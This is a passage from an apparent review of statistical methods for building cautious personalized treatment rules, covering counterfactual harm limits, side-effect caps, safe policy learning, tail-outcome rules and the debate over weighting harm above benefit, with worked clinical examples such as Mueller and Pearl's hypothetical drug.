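Another approach is to give harm extra weight when scoring a rule, without fixing a maximum. Richens and colleagues subtract β times the expected harm from each patient's utility, where β is a number they call harm aversion. An action's score is then its expected benefit minus (1 + β) times its expected harm. This is the same trade-off as in the harm-limited rule, except that the user chooses β directly.

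They tried this on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to pooled data from randomized trials that predicts how much a given daily dose reduces symptoms. They measured harm against taking no drug. With no penalty for harm, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with a harm aversion of 100 it was 17.3 mg. They also found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one could halve the expected harm while giving up 0.2% of the effect, and an even lower dose could cut the harm by 90% while giving up 2%.

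Those figures suggest that the last few milligrams add little benefit and a lot of harm, but they depend on how the model links a patient's outcomes at different doses. It represents each patient's response as a smooth curve whose shape varies at random, plus a noise term that is the same at every dose. The noise therefore cancels out of the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without the drug, and only patients with unfavourable curves count as harmed. If part of the noise differed between doses, the harm rate would be different, even though the trial data might be the same.

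Richens and colleagues also argue that no score based only on actual outcomes can replace a harm penalty. They prove that, for any such score, the relationship between actions and outcomes could change so that the best-scoring action is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. In their example, an analyst penalizes variable outcomes, which initially favours lower, safer doses. If outcomes then became more variable in untreated patients than in treated ones, the same penalty could favour a dose that is less effective and more harmful. A harm penalty avoids this problem only if the analyst knows how each patient's outcomes under different actions pair up.

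Ben-Michael and colleagues do not assume that this is known. They give a value to each life a treatment saves and a cost to each life it takes. Let w be the cost divided by the value, so that w = 2 means that causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one. If the treatment itself costs nothing and the harm rate were known, the best rule would be

treat if τ(x) ≥ (w − 1) · h(x).

So Wu and colleagues' definitions lead to β = w − 1. They make a slip in the algebra and give a different conversion, which applies only when benefits have more weight than harms.

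Because h(x) is unknown, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule whose loss would be smallest in the worst case. The loss has to be measured against some alternative, and the choice of alternative changes the rule. Suppose w = 2:

- If the alternative is to treat nobody, the treatment must at least double the survival rate or halve the death rate. This is the pessimistic rule with β = 1.
- If the alternative is the best rule possible with full knowledge of h(x), a factor of 1.5 is enough.
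- If the alternative is to treat everyone, any average gain is enough, as in the standard rule.

A drug that raises survival from 20% to 35% multiplies it by 1.75, so it would fail the first comparison and pass the other two. All three rules account for the worst case, but they guard against different mistakes, because withholding a treatment can also lead to a bad outcome.

To see how these mistakes trade off in the catheter data, Ben-Michael and colleagues varied w from 0.5 to 2 and learned simple decision trees based on ten clinical characteristics. A tree that gives the catheter to almost everyone could harm up to 30% of patients, while one that gives it to almost no one could deprive up to 25% of a benefit. The standard rule could harm up to 6% and deprive more than 18%, and it had lower predicted mortality than either extreme.

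Ben-Michael and colleagues show that penalties and limits lead to the same set of rules when the alternative is to treat everyone or no one. In that case, every penalty produces some harm rate, and a limit set at that rate selects the same patients. This equivalence does not hold when the alternative is the best possible rule, because the worst case then depends on the unknown harm rate in a more complicated way.

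The two approaches can still differ in practice. With a fixed penalty, a patient's treatment depends only on that patient's characteristics, but the total harm depends on who comes to the hospital. A fixed limit keeps the total harm within λ, but makes a patient's treatment depend on who else is in the population.

In the three-group example, suppose the hospital also counts an equal number of patients who cannot take the drug. Treating all the original patients could then harm at most 7% of this larger population, so even the pessimistic rule would treat every severe case, although nothing about those patients has changed. Wu and colleagues' method allows this because it recalculates β for each new set of patients. A developer could therefore meet a harm limit by adding patients whom the rule never treats, so whoever sets the limit must also specify the population.

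### Changes from current care

The rules above count harm only among patients who get the treatment, so they leave out deaths caused by withdrawing it. Scauda and colleagues use current care as the baseline, so they count those deaths too. With two treatments, patients who already get the better one for people with their characteristics keep it. The others switch in order of average gain divided by the worst-case harm of switching, starting with the highest ratio, until the total worst-case harm reaches the limit.

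This changes the effect of a strict limit. If the limit is zero and some harm is possible in every group, Wu and colleagues' rule would treat nobody, even if the drug were already in common use. Scauda and colleagues' rule would leave every patient's treatment as it is. Keeping current care is hardly cautious if that care is poor, but nobody would be worse off because of the rule.

With three or more treatments, a patient could switch to the best option or to one in between. For good-or-bad outcomes, Scauda and colleagues prove that the best approach is always to move patients straight to the treatment with the highest average outcome for their characteristics, or to leave them where they are. They call this leapfrogging. Patients still move in order of gain per unit of worst-case harm, and the order can be very different from a ranking by average gain. In one of their examples, there are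 three treatments and two groups of patients:

| Patients who would switch | Chance of a good outcome now | Chance after switching | Order by average gain | Order by gain ÷ worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, on treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 1 | 3 |
| Group 1, on treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 2 | 4 |
| Group 2, on treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 3 | 1 |
| Group 2, on treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 4 | 2 |

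Patients in group 2 go first because only 5% of them have a bad outcome after switching, so the switch can harm at most 5%. If the outcomes cannot be negatively correlated, the patients in group 1 on treatment 0 move up from third place to second.

Leapfrogging can fail when outcomes are scored on a scale. Suppose that on current care 70% of patients score 0 and 30% score 2. A middle option gives everyone a score of 1, and the option with the highest average gives 40% a score of 0 and 60% a score of 2. Moving everyone to the middle option raises the average score from 0.6 to 1, with an average loss of 0.3 if patients who lose nothing count as zero. Moving two-thirds of patients to the option with the highest average also raises the average score to 1, but the average loss could be as large as 0.4. The middle option is better here because it leaves no one with a score of 0. Scauda and colleagues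 therefore require the option with the highest average to be at least as likely as every other option to reach any given score.

They tried the method on I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that compares many drugs given before surgery. Their data covered 987 patients, ten arms including a control, and four tumour types. A good outcome meant no invasive cancer remained at surgery. For each tumour type, they took the arm with the highest response rate as the best treatment. They then ranked the other 24 combinations of tumour type and treatment by how urgently patients should switch.

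The ranking depended on the assumption about how outcomes pair up. Agreement between rankings is measured on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If the true response rates were known, the ranking by average gain would have an agreement of 0.83 with the harm-aware ranking that rules out negative correlation, but only 0.61 with the worst-case ranking.

The trial was also too small to establish any of these rankings reliably. Only four patients with one tumour type received the drug AMG 386, for example. When Scauda and colleagues simulated trials of the same size, the estimated top three or top six combinations typically included only about half of the true ones. They then sorted the combinations into tiers, placing one above another if there was a more than 70% probability that its score was higher. By average gain, and by the score that rules out negative correlation,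 the top tier contained only one combination, triple-negative tumours with the control treatment. By the worst-case score, it contained three combinations, all with the control treatment.

Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration, not clinical advice, but they suggest that regulators might use such tiers, along with clinical review, to decide which treatments to discontinue for a given tumour type. The simulations show that such a decision would be unreliable with a trial of this size. The response rates may also be biased, because I-SPY2 assigned more patients to the drugs that seemed to be working for their tumour type.

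The method sets a single limit on harm for the whole population, so it can concentrate the harm in one group. A hospital could add a separate limit for each group, but it would then no longer have a single ranking of all patients.

### Repeated decisions

Many treatments involve a series of decisions. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from past sequences of actions and results which action leads to the best total outcome over the long run. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for harm. For each past decision, they estimate the chance that the chosen action gave a worse result than a reference action would have. They multiply this chance by a weight, β, subtract the product from the recorded outcome, and run a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted data. They also describe a version that limits total harm, and show that both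 versions give the same policy if the limit is set to match the penalty.

The harm estimate again depends on an assumed correlation. In the version they use as an example, the chance of harm from choosing action a over the reference a′ is

Φ[(r(a′) − r(a)) ÷ σ], with σ² = σa² + σa′² − 2ρσaσa′.

Here r is the average outcome of an action, σa and σa′ are the standard deviations of the outcomes, and Φ is the normal distribution function. If an action raises the average by one standard deviation, the chance of harm is 24% when ρ = 0, 16% when ρ = 0.5, and about 1% when ρ = 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

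They tested the method on the simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months. There were four groups of drug combinations, and one of them served as the reference. With ρ = 0, the results were:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Learned with β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
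| Learned with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The penalty cut estimated harm by more than half at the lowest β and by about three-quarters at the highest, while the average outcome fell by 12% to 16%. All three policies still did far better than the treatment in the records. But the patients were simulated, and Li and colleagues calculated the harm rates from the assumed correlation.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with ρ at 0.5 and 1. The policies they learned with a penalty changed, but the harm rates of the other policies did not, although they should depend on ρ according to the formula. Li and colleagues seem to have scored every policy with one fixed correlation. If so, the test shows how the assumed correlation affects what the algorithm learns, but not how much harm the policies would cause if the assumption were wrong.

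This method also measures harm one month at a time. If a patient does worse this month on a drug that prevents resistance next year, the month counts as harmful even if the patient is better off overall. And a drug that looks harmless each month could leave a patient worse off after five years. Limiting that kind of harm would require comparing the whole course of a patient's illness under two policies, but the data show only one of them.

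## What other ways are there to make a rule cautious?

A harm limit depends on how each patient would fare both with and without a treatment, and no trial can observe both outcomes for the same patient. Developers can avoid this problem by basing the rule on what trials do record. They can cap side effects, depart from current care only where the data show a gain, or protect the patients or groups with the worst outcomes.

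### Capping side effects

Wang, Fu and Zeng (2018), in *Learning Optimal Personalized Treatment Rules in Consideration of Benefit and Risk*, treat benefit and risk as separate outcomes. If Y is the benefit, S is the adverse event and c is the cap, the problem is to

maximize E[Y(π)] subject to E[S(π)] ≤ c,

where Y(π) and S(π) are a patient's outcomes under the rule π. The solution takes the form

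treat if τ(x) − b · r(x) > 0,

where r(x) is the extra risk of the adverse event on the treatment. This is the formula for a harm-limited rule, with r(x) in place of the harm rate and b in place of β. The difference, as Wu and colleagues note, is that a trial can measure r(x), by subtracting the adverse event rate in one arm from the rate in the other.

Wang, Fu and Zeng applied their method to a randomized trial of two insulin treatments for type 2 diabetes. The benefit was better blood sugar control, and the risk was the rate of hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar. Three of the 18 patient characteristics most influenced the choice of insulin: long-term blood sugar, fasting blood sugar and body mass index. The rule kept hypoglycaemia under control in the data used to derive it and in separate test data.

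A hypothetical example shows how the cap works. A strong insulin brings more patients to their blood sugar target than a mild one, but it also causes more severe lows:

| Patients | On target with mild, strong | Severe lows with mild, strong | Extra on target ÷ extra lows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 60%, 75% | 2%, 4% | 7.5 |
| Frail half | 50%, 60% | 6%, 18% | 0.8 |

With a cap of 5%, the robust patients get the strong insulin and the frail ones get the mild one. No rule could meet a cap below 4%, because 4% of patients have severe lows even if everyone takes the mild insulin.

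The cap does not cover losses on the main outcome. As many as 25% of the robust patients could miss their target on the strong insulin but reach it on the mild one, and none of these losses would count toward the cap. An average cap can also leave one group at high risk. A cap of 11% would allow everyone to take the strong insulin, although 18% of frail patients would then have a severe low.

Li, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Utility based approach in individualized optimal dose selection using machine learning methods*, penalize risk patient by patient. They score each dose by its predicted chances of working and of being toxic, and one version triples the weight on toxicity once a patient's predicted risk reaches 30%. If efficacy and toxicity otherwise count equally, a dose with a 75% chance of working and a 31% chance of toxicity scores 44 without the penalty, and a dose with chances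 of 60% and 29% scores 31. The penalty lowers the first dose's score to −18, so the patient gets the second.

Some of their scores depend on how often a dose is both effective and toxic in the same patient. Unlike the pairing behind the harm rate, this frequency can be observed in the data, because both outcomes occur on the same dose. In their simulations, modelling the link between efficacy and toxicity made little difference.

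Many patients with diabetes change treatment several times. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate cap on risk for each stage of treatment, using an algorithm that works backwards from the last decision. Separate caps suit acute events such as hypoglycaemia, but they do not directly limit the total risk across stages. With a 5% cap at each of four stages, up to 20% of patients could have an event.

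### Departing from current care only on evidence

A cap on side effects does not protect patients from a mistaken estimate of the benefit. One of Li and colleagues' other versions accounts for this uncertainty by choosing the dose most likely to beat a standard dose. Suppose one dose is estimated to score 2 points above the standard, with a standard error of 1, and another is estimated to score 4 points above it, with a standard error of 4. The first has a 98% chance of beating the standard and the second has an 84% chance, so the patient gets the first. But the method can never choose the standard dose, because a dose cannot beat itself, so it picks an alternative even if every alternative is probably worse.

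*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses current practice as a fallback. Its method is for data collected under a fixed rule, such as treating everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Nobody below the cutoff has had the treatment, so the data cannot directly show how those patients would do on it. The method assumes that patients with similar scores have similar average outcomes, and uses this to calculate a range of possible average outcomes for those patients. It then picks the rule with the best average outcome in the worst case within that range. The data show the current rule's average directly, so the new rule cannot do worse on average unless the assumption is wrong or the sample is misleading.

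Suppose a hospital gives a drug to patients whose illness scores 5 or more for severity. Survival on the drug is 76% at a score of 5 and lower at higher scores. Doctors believe a one-point difference in severity changes average survival by at most 4 percentage points, with or without the drug.

| Score | Survival without the drug | Survival with the drug | Safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% (observed) | 68–84% (inferred) | Continue without the drug |
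| 4 | 70% (observed) | 72–80% (inferred) | Start the drug |
| 5 | 66–74% (inferred) | 76% (observed) | Continue the drug |

At a score of 4, even the lowest possible survival with the drug is higher than survival without it. At a score of 3, the drug might help or harm on average, so the rule keeps patients on current care. If few patients have scored 5, their survival rate is also uncertain. With a margin of error of 3 percentage points, survival on the drug at a score of 4 could be as low as 69%, so the safe rule would leave everyone's treatment unchanged.

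This caution can limit how much a rule improves outcomes. In an example from Ben-Michael and colleagues, an action would help everyone, but the current rule takes it only at level 10 and above. The safe rule lowers the cutoff to level 4, which raises the average outcome by 2.5%. Taking the action for everyone would raise it by 4.2%.

They applied the method to 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a points system flags some arrestees as likely to commit a violent crime. The existing cutoff was 4 points. If a violent crime was counted as 1 to 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raised the cutoff to 6, which removed 95% of the flags. If it was counted as worse than that, the cutoff stayed at 4. The data did not rule out that removing flags would increase violent crime. The cutoff rose because the assumed benefit of fewer flags outweighed the largest increase in crime that the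 analysis allowed for. A hospital that included costs in the same way could adopt a "safe" rule that lowered survival.

The points system only advises judges, who make the final decision. When Ben-Michael and colleagues set the method's penalty on judges' decisions to require cash bail instead of on the flags, the method kept the existing points system unless they ignored sampling error.

The method protects the average outcome, so gains for some patients can offset losses for others. A safe rule may therefore leave some subgroups or individuals worse off.

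Algorithms that learn from past records often use a similar form of caution, called pessimism. They lower the estimated value of any treatment for which the records contain little evidence. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 similar patients survived on drug A, and 16 of 20 survived on drug B. Drug B has the higher survival rate, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, compared with 67% to 73% for drug A. An algorithm that compares the lower ends of these intervals chooses drug A.

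This kind of pessimism falls back on the treatment with the most evidence, which is usually but not always current care. It protects only against errors from small samples. If doctors gave drug A mainly to healthier patients, for reasons missing from the records, more data would only make the algorithm more confident in a biased estimate.

### Protecting the worst outcomes

A rule can also aim to improve the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) looks for the rule that makes a chosen quantile as high as possible, such as the 10th percentile, which separates the worst tenth of outcomes from the rest. *On Robustness of Individualized Decision Rules* (Qi, Pang and Liu, 2023) looks for the rule that most improves the average of the worst outcomes, such as the lowest tenth.

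These goals can lead to different choices, as in this invented example of three cancer drugs:

| Drug | Survival in months | Average | 10th percentile | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% live 10, 80% live 30 | 26.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| B | 8% live 1, 12% live 14, 80% live 32 | 27.4 | 14 | 3.6 |
| C | 20% live 5, 80% live 36 | 29.8 | 5 | 5.0 |

Drug C has the best average and drug B has the best 10th percentile, although 8% of patients on B die after a month. The 10th percentile would be the same if those patients lived for a year. The tail average depends on how long they live, and drug A has the best one. The tail average also gives some protection if future patients differ from those in the trial, because it is the lowest average that could result if no outcome became more than ten times as common.

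A randomized trial can estimate all these figures, because each arm shows the full range of outcomes on one drug. But protecting the worst outcomes can conflict with limiting counterfactual harm. If drug C is current care, switching everyone to drug A doubles survival for the worst tenth but harms 80% of patients, because everyone who would have lived 36 months on C lives at most 30 months on A. A tail-average rule would require the switch, but a harm limit would rule it out.

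Quantile rules are of little use for yes/no outcomes. If more than 10% of patients die under every available rule, the 10th percentile outcome is death under all of them, even if one rule saves many more lives than another.

### Requiring a minimum effect in each group

A rule can also treat a group only if its average gain is large enough. *The R.O.A.D. to precision medicine* (Bertsimas, Koulouras and Margonis, 2024) introduces a method, R.O.A.D., that can include this requirement. The method uses patient records to build a decision tree that assigns treatments to subgroups. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, which can make a good treatment look harmful. R.O.A.D. therefore matches treated and untreated patients with similar predicted risk, and gives extra weight to treated patients who did well.

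The size of that weight affects how many patients the tree treats. The 2024 paper tested trees that decide who should get a drug after surgery for gastrointestinal tumours, using data from 557 patients who had never received it. With a weight of 1.5, the trees would have treated 85% of the patients who had recurrences and spared 76% of the others the drug. With a weight of 3.25, they would have treated 94% of the patients who had recurrences but spared only 52% of the others.

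In *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation*, Bertsimas, Koulouras and colleagues (2025) choose the weight so that the estimated average outcomes match those of a particular trial. If that trial found no overall benefit, they propose recommending the treatment only to subgroups whose estimated gain exceeds a clinically meaningful minimum. If the trial found a benefit, they reverse the constraint to make it harder to withhold treatment.

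Their demonstration applied the reversed constraint to chemotherapy after surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. In the matched records, 34% of patients who had chemotherapy were free of recurrence after five years, compared with 38% of those who had surgery alone. The trial had reported 49% and 39%, respectively. Reweighting brought the estimates into line with the trial, but many patterns of subgroup effects could produce the same averages.

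One tree recommended chemotherapy for three subgroups containing 186 of the 216 matched patients. The original trial's investigators then checked the recommendations on their own patients. Among those for whom the tree recommended chemotherapy, median time without recurrence was 40.8 months with it and 16.8 months without. But two of the three subgroups showed no benefit when examined separately. Bertsimas and colleagues say this is not a problem because doctors would ignore those two recommendations. Requiring a minimum effect would not solve this, because the requirement would apply to estimated gains, which may not be real in a small subgroup, and even a real average gain would not limit the harm rate.

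The table compares these approaches with the harm limit.

| Approach | What it protects | Data that identify it | What it assumes | How patients can still get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm limit | Individuals, from doing worse than under the baseline | Trial arms give only a range | How outcomes pair up, or the worst case | Some miss a treatment that would help; harm within the limit may fall on one group |
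| Adverse event cap | Patients, from a recorded side effect | Event rates in each arm | The recorded events are the ones that matter | Losses on the main outcome do not count; an average cap can leave one group at high risk |
| Safe policy learning | The average outcome, from falling below current care | Outcomes under the current rule, plus a range for other choices | How quickly outcomes can change between similar patients | Gains for some can hide losses for others; poor care may continue |
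| Pessimism | The average outcome, from estimates based on few patients | Past outcomes on each treatment | The records capture why patients got different treatments | Hidden bias can favour a bad treatment; good but rare treatments stay unused |
| Quantile and tail-average rules | The worst outcomes in the population | The full range of outcomes in each arm | Which part of the range matters most | Most patients may lose so that the worst outcomes improve |
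| Minimum effect | The average gain in each treated group | Average outcomes by group and arm | Estimates are reliable in small groups | Some treated patients may do worse; groups with smaller gains go untreated |

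## Should a rule give up average benefit to spare some patients harm?

A harm limit that changes a treatment rule usually lowers the average outcome. Some statisticians think this loss is never justified. Much of their debate with defenders of harm limits has been about one hypothetical drug.

### The drug that kills only men

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a randomized trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, so it cuts deaths by 28 percentage points. The figures are the same for men and women. The trial results alone are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from none to 21% of either sex.

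After the drug's approval, a survey records what happens when patients decide for themselves whether to take it. In each sex, 70% do. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't, perhaps because many of the women who take it are already very ill.

Together, the trial and the survey fix the number of men the drug kills. The men who chose it and survived make up 70% × 70% = 49% of all men. But the trial shows that only 49% would survive if every man took the drug, so the men who avoided it would add no survivors. All of them would die on it. Similarly, the men who avoided the drug and survived make up 30% × 70% = 21% of all men, which is everyone who would survive if no man took it. Every man who chose the drug would therefore have died without it. The same subtraction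 works for women:

| Patients | Share of their sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

So the drug saves 49% of men, kills 21%, and makes no difference to the other 30%. It saves 28% of women and kills none, because the women who choose it would all die without it, and those who avoid it would all survive if they took it.

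Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman can take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a real decision, though they do not say he should refuse it. They also want researchers to look for a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. If doctors could withhold it from those men alone, 70% of men would survive.

The calculation assumes that a man who chooses the drug would have had the same outcome if a trial had assigned it to him. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a study can change how patients respond. The trial and the survey must also cover the same kind of people. Dawid and Senn (2023) consider this very unlikely in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with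 ibuprofen. The two halves had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the start, and outcomes differed even among patients taking lumiracoxib. A trial and a survey would probably differ more than these two halves did.

The invented figures do not allow such differences. If 71% of the men who chose the drug had survived instead of 70%, those survivors would make up 49.7% of all men. That is more than the trial's survival rate with every man on the drug, so the two sources would contradict each other.

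### The case for the average

Dawid and Senn also object to using the harm rate even when it is known exactly. In their example, 49% of men survive if all get the drug, and 21% survive if none do. The benefit rate is also 49%, and the harm rate is also 21%. A cautious rule that requires the benefit rate to be more than three times the harm rate would therefore withhold the drug from men, and 28 more men in every hundred would die than if all were treated. Dawid and Senn "find it hard to construe this as ethical", and they call the approach "dangerously misguided".

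Their objection depends on doctors being unable to tell the 21% from the 49% in advance. A doctor who withholds the drug to protect the first group therefore also withholds it from the second. If doctors could tell the groups apart, both sides would give the drug only to the 49%.

Mueller and Pearl think that a patient has reason to care about the harm rate even when he does not know his type. They imagine a trial of a pain-relief drug in which 10% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients die. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They say everyone would consider the drug safe in the first case. In the second, patients with mild pain would be afraid to take it, but some in unbearable pain would accept the risk.

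But a patient who does not know his type has a 10% chance of dying in either case, whether or not he takes the drug. The only difference is that in the second case the drug might kill him or save him. The dispute is largely about whether that difference should affect the decision.

Sarvet and Stensrud say that if policymakers give extra weight to counterfactual harm, then in general more people will die. They add that nobody can directly observe whether a policy designed to limit such harm has worked. In their view, a regulator who adopts such a policy imposes an unverifiable belief on everyone else. Still, they say they are not promoting either approach.

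Dawid and Senn go further and question whether a patient has two definite potential outcomes at all. If chance events after the prescription affect who recovers, there may be no fact about what would have happened on the other treatment. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) takes this concern seriously but keeps counterfactuals, in a version where the outcome on the other treatment can be probabilistic.

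### What the survey really adds

Dawid and Senn consider the survey useful because it reveals the effect of a patient characteristic, namely which treatment the patient or doctor would choose if free to do so. In the table above, this intended choice predicts men's outcomes far better than the trial's averages do, and a doctor can learn it by asking.

If men who want the drug get it and the others do not, 70% of men survive, just as in the survey. All women should get it, because 49% of them then survive, compared with 40% when they choose for themselves. A standard rule that takes account of sex and intention would therefore treat all women and only those men who want the drug. The drug would then kill nobody, even though the rule is based only on average survival.

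In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud prove that combined trial and survey data show that a treatment must harm somebody exactly when the same data show that it lowers average survival among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. In their view, Mueller and Pearl found a difference between the two approaches only because they used the survey to calculate the harm rate but not to compare averages.

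However, the proof covers only harm that the data establish. A treatment may improve average survival in every group that doctors can identify and still harm some patients. A standard rule would give it to everyone, while a harm-averse rule might not.

Dawid and Senn show that even the combined data can leave the harm rate uncertain. In their example, which uses the same trial and a different survey, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that applying a harm-averse rule may not require the exact figure. The benefit rate is always 28 points above the harm rate, so it is more than three times the harm rate whenever the harm rate is below 14%. Since the harm rate here is at most 12%, patients get the drug under both the cautious rule and the standard rule.

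In another example with the same trial, the harm rate could be as high as 16%, so the cautious rule yields no decision. Watson and Beckers then assume that the drug does not lower any patient's chance of recovery, although a patient may still do worse on it through bad luck. This lowers the highest possible harm rate to 11.5%, and under the rule patients get the drug. But the assumption already settles most of the dispute, because many people who worry about harm would accept, without calculating a harm rate, a drug that lowered nobody's chance of recovery.

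### Russian roulette

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) apply the extra weight on harm to a choice with an obvious answer. A player has to spin and fire one of two guns, each loaded with a single bullet. The six-chamber gun gives an 83.3% chance of survival, and the seven-chamber gun gives 85.7%.

Suppose that the six-chamber gun is the baseline and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The two spins are independent, so switching to the seven-chamber gun would save the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 14.3% and kill him with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 11.9%. Doubling the second figure gives 23.8%, which is more than 14.3%, so under this weighting the player should keep the six-chamber gun, even though it is more likely to kill him.

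The choice also depends on the baseline. If the player starts with the seven-chamber gun, the same weights favor keeping it. The extra weight on harm here only makes him reluctant to switch, without making him safer.

One remedy Gelman and Mikhaeil discuss is to replace each outcome with its probability before deciding what counts as harm. Switching to the seven-chamber gun raises the player's chance of survival, so it counts as a benefit and not a harm. In medicine, a treatment would then harm only those patients whose chance of a good outcome it lowers. A doctor usually has to estimate that chance from patients with similar characteristics, so this definition is very close to interventionist harm.

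Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, criticize this remedy for that reason. They prove that, under mild conditions, a score based on these probabilities leads to the same decisions as some ordinary score, so the extra weight on causing harm disappears. The remedy is also ambiguous, because the original weights can be written as a different formula that gives the same values when outcomes are certain. Applying that formula to the guns' survival probabilities again leads to choosing the six-chamber gun.

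They also argue that the original choice is absurd only because of the setting. Suppose that 83% of arrestees would avoid a new arrest if a judge released them before trial, and 86% would if the judge imposed cash bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of them and causes one for 12%. A judge who cares more about the harm the state does could reasonably choose release, even though it leads to more arrests.

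This defence is weaker than it seems, because bail also takes money or liberty from arrestees. Release could also come out ahead on an ordinary score that subtracts these losses. Similarly, a drug's unpleasant side effects may justify withholding it despite a small gain in survival, without giving extra weight to the deaths it causes.

### A ranking that runs in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud designed their tuberculosis example to show that rankings by harm can run in a circle. Untreated patients either die or keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, weak ones cure one-sixth, and the rest develop resistant disease, which is worse after the strong drugs. Suppose a hospital changes its treatment whenever the new option helps at least as many patients as it harms:

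- **No treatment to strong antibiotics.** The half whom the antibiotics cure are all better off. So is anyone who would have died untreated but instead gets resistant disease. The change helps between a half and two-thirds of patients and harms the rest.
- **Strong to weak antibiotics.** Everyone who would have had extensively resistant disease is better off. So is anyone who now gets a cure without side effects instead of a cure with them. Again, the change helps between a half and two-thirds.
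- **Weak antibiotics to no treatment.** Most patients now have a latent infection instead of a resistant one. The change helps between two-thirds and five-sixths.

Every change met its test, but the hospital is back where it started. These ranges allow for every way a patient's outcomes could be paired. The first two steps would be ties only if the correlation were perfectly negative.

Expected utility cannot produce such a circle, because it gives each option a single number. But the numbers depend on how somebody scores the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud try three sets of scores, all of which keep the outcomes in the same order:

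| Scores for the six outcomes, from death to a cure without side effects | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong antibiotics rank first under the second set of scores and last under the third. Suitable scores can produce any order of the three options. Expected utility guarantees a consistent ranking, but the hospital still has to decide how much worse a resistant infection is than a latent one.

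The circle can arise only when there are at least three options and more than two possible outcomes. If patients could only survive or die, the number helped minus the number harmed would equal the difference in the number of survivors, so the options would rank by survival rate and could not form a circle. The circle also arises because the count ignores how much each patient gains or loses, so a patient who avoids side effects counts as much as one who avoids death.

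The circle also depends on the hospital's test. If the hospital required a new treatment to help more than twice as many patients as it harmed, it would never switch away from no treatment. It could also avoid the circle by keeping a single baseline, such as no treatment. Against that baseline, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients and weak ones at least two-thirds, so strong antibiotics are clearly less harmful. The circle appears only when each new treatment becomes the baseline for the next comparison, as happens when a hospital measures harm against current care and keeps updating that care.

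Koch and colleagues give a more general answer by proving that preferences about harm are consistent if they apply to a patient's whole set of potential outcomes, including those that never happen. The circle arises when someone considers only two options at a time.

For example, suppose the hospital scores each option by how many of the other two it beats for each patient. If the outcomes are independent, the average score is 1.11 for giving no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics, and 0.89 for weak antibiotics, so the ranking has no circle. But if weak antibiotics were not available, strong antibiotics would come first, because they beat giving no treatment for 58% of patients. The approach is consistent for a fixed list of options, but adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two.

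### Why harm might still matter more

Consistency does not show that anyone ought to give harm extra weight. The usual moral argument for doing so is that a doctor's duty not to harm patients is stronger than the duty to benefit them.

Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a doctor saves one life either by withholding a drug from a patient it would kill or by giving it to a patient it would save. Saving the first patient counts for more only if treating is an action and withholding treatment is not. They also cite the medical ethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who say doctors must avoid imposing risks of harm, and who judge such risks by a standard of due care. A doctor who uses a treatment that trials have shown to be no worse than the alternative can meet that standard even if the treatment harms some patients.

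The duty not to harm is also hard to turn into a number. It may justify a somewhat worse average outcome, but a hospital cannot work out from it whether to give up one life or twenty-eight to avoid causing twenty-one deaths. Someone has to choose how much weight the duty gets, just as someone has to score the outcomes in the tuberculosis example.

Scauda and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using harm to decide who gets treated first. They think almost any large intervention will harm somebody, and that it is very hard to say whether men should get Mueller and Pearl's drug if nothing more is known about them. But if there is not enough of the drug for everyone, they argue that women should get it first.

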